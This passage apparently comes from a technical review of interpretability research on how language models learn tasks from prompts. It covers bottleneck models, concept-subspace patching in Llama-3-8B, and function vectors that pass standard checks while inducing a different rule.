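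Ordinary eight-layer models learn familiar problems from a prompt about as well as models with a bottleneck, so in-context learning in general does not require one. Whether a particular language model has a bottleneck has to be tested on that model.

These experiments do not rule out the bottleneck view. The search examines one state at a time, so it could miss a vector that works only in combination with others. Regression is also an unusual task, and the researchers suggest that a deep model may approximate the least-squares solution in a single pass, without first storing the weights. Forcing a bottleneck also seems to help. Models trained with the extra term do as well as ordinary models or better on unfamiliar prompts, and they adapt better in one test where the rule changes partway through the prompt. If compact task representations help in this way, ordinary training on varied text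 might produce them too, though that is speculation.

### A small subspace near the output

A more recent account replaces the single vector with a small set of directions. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, start from linear regression in which the weights w vary only within a low-dimensional subspace:

> w = Uβ

U has r columns, far fewer than the number of entries in w, so a learner only needs to estimate the r numbers in β. Tang and colleagues reason that if language models do something similar, the useful information about a task should occupy a small part of the hidden state.

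They tested this in Llama-3-8B on 34 factual relations, such as a country and its capital. Each prompt had 12 demonstrations. A "clean" prompt kept the pairs intact, and a "corrupted" one broke the relation, for example by shuffling the outputs. They then copied all or part of the query token's state at layer 30 of 32 from the clean run to the corrupted run.

| What the experimenters copied | Dimensions | Accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
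|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 40.0% | 0% |
| The concept subspace | 73 | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| Everything else | 4,023 | 40.0% | 0% |
| The whole state | 4,096 | 65.5% | 98.1% |
| Clean prompt, for comparison | – | 66.0% | 100% |

Less than 2% of the dimensions account for most of the effect. In a related test, Tang and colleagues tried to make the model follow a different relation from the one in its prompt. Copying the concept subspace succeeded 58.8% of the time. Copying a random subspace of the same size succeeded 2.3% of the time, and copying one from an unrelated task 3.3%, so which directions are copied matters, not just how many.

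But these results may show the transfer of answers rather than rules. The clean and corrupted runs have the same query, so if the clean state already encodes "Paris", copying it can produce "Paris" without transferring the rule "name the capital". The state very probably does encode the answer two layers before the output. The effect of copying also rises steeply after layer 21, as expected if the state increasingly contains the answer. Function vectors, by contrast, lose their effect in late layers.

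The size of the subspace supports the same conclusion. Tang and colleagues find the subspace by measuring how hidden states vary together with a matrix of targets, Y. If each row of Y depended only on the relation, Y would have at most 34 different rows, so neither its rank nor the subspace's dimension could exceed 34. The subspace has between 68 and 73 dimensions, so Y must encode more than the relation, and the answers are an obvious candidate.

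A dummy query would resolve this. If the 73 dimensions from a prompt ending in "Japan" made the model answer "Paris" when asked about France, they would have to contain the rule. Tang and colleagues do not claim to have recovered the full mechanism. Their result is compatible with the route claim but doesn't provide much support for it, since everything has to pass through the last position by layer 30 anyway.

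### Vectors that pass the tests and do another task

Recovery can also mislead because a vector may raise accuracy by inducing the wrong task. An informal experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, which was not peer-reviewed, used prompts that shift a month forward by k, so that "March" becomes "June" when k is 3. The experimenters extracted a function vector for each of the 12 shifts. The demonstrations used all 12 months in some conditions and only a few, such as September to December, in others.

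The vectors from the restricted prompts passed three common checks. The model could do the task with demonstrations in the prompt, even for months that were not in the demonstrations. Vectors from separate halves of the prompts were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. Injecting the vectors raised average accuracy from 8% to 26%.

With vectors from the September-to-December prompts, the model named a month next to the one in the query about 95% of the time, regardless of the intended k. The vectors had induced "give a neighboring month" instead of "shift by k".

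The average doesn't show this because a neighboring month is sometimes the right answer. If the vectors for shifts of 0, 1 and 11 worked perfectly and the other nine failed completely, average accuracy would be 3/12, or 25%, almost exactly the reported figure.

The experimenters attribute the failure to a lack of variety in the demonstrations. Prompts that drew from all 12 months contained between eight and nine different months on average, and their vectors mostly induced the right shift. Prompts restricted to September through December contained about three, and no choice of layer or strength made their vectors work. The experiments covered one model and one family of tasks, so it is unclear how often the problem occurs elsewhere.

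The model did the right task when it had the demonstrations. This matters for the bottleneck because the value of k must have reached the answer somehow, and these vectors didn't carry it. A high recovery figure would therefore be poor evidence of mechanism, even if the vector were stable and had a large effect. One also has to check that the vector induces the same rule as the demonstrations, by counting how often the outputs fit the most plausible rival rule on queries where the two rules give different answers.

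The route claim could still be true. A function vector contains the average outputs of a few selected heads, and k might reach the last position through other heads. The full hidden state at the arrow would then contain k even though the function vector doesn't. But when the experimenters copied hidden states instead, the vectors for the middle shifts had no useful effect, so there is no positive evidence for this possibility.

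### Whether everything fits

The claim that a single vector captures the whole task is the hardest to defend. When the rule is a boundary between short and long strings, injecting states from several labels recovers more of the behavior than injecting the single state at the last arrow. When an answer has several parts, each part needs its own sub-task vector. Mixing two task vectors only roughly reproduces task superposition. Hendel and colleagues don't really claim completeness for such cases, and they acknowledge that they studied simple tasks for which one vector is enough and that more complex tasks may need a more elaborate set of parameters.

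Even in simple classification, different parts of what the demonstrations teach may become available at different layers. In their work on task recognition and task learning, Yang and colleagues projected each layer's hidden states onto the output vocabulary. The correct label scored higher than the incorrect one after only a few layers, but the labels as a group did not outscore unrelated words until much later. A vector from a layer in between could therefore favor "positive" over "negative" without making the model answer with either word.

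This doesn't rule out a single vector, because each layer adds to the same running sum, so a later state can contain both kinds of information. The projection also detects only information that points toward output words, so the model may represent the set of labels earlier in another form. But if the experimenter takes the state from a later layer, it is more likely to contain the answer to the original query, and fewer layers remain to apply the rule to a new query.

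Learned task vectors are the best evidence that a single vector could carry everything a model learns from demonstrations, because injecting one sometimes induces a task as well as demonstrations do. A hidden state in LLaMA-7B has 4,096 numbers, which is more than enough to encode most of the rules in these experiments. But the model may never produce such a vector in an ordinary few-shot run.
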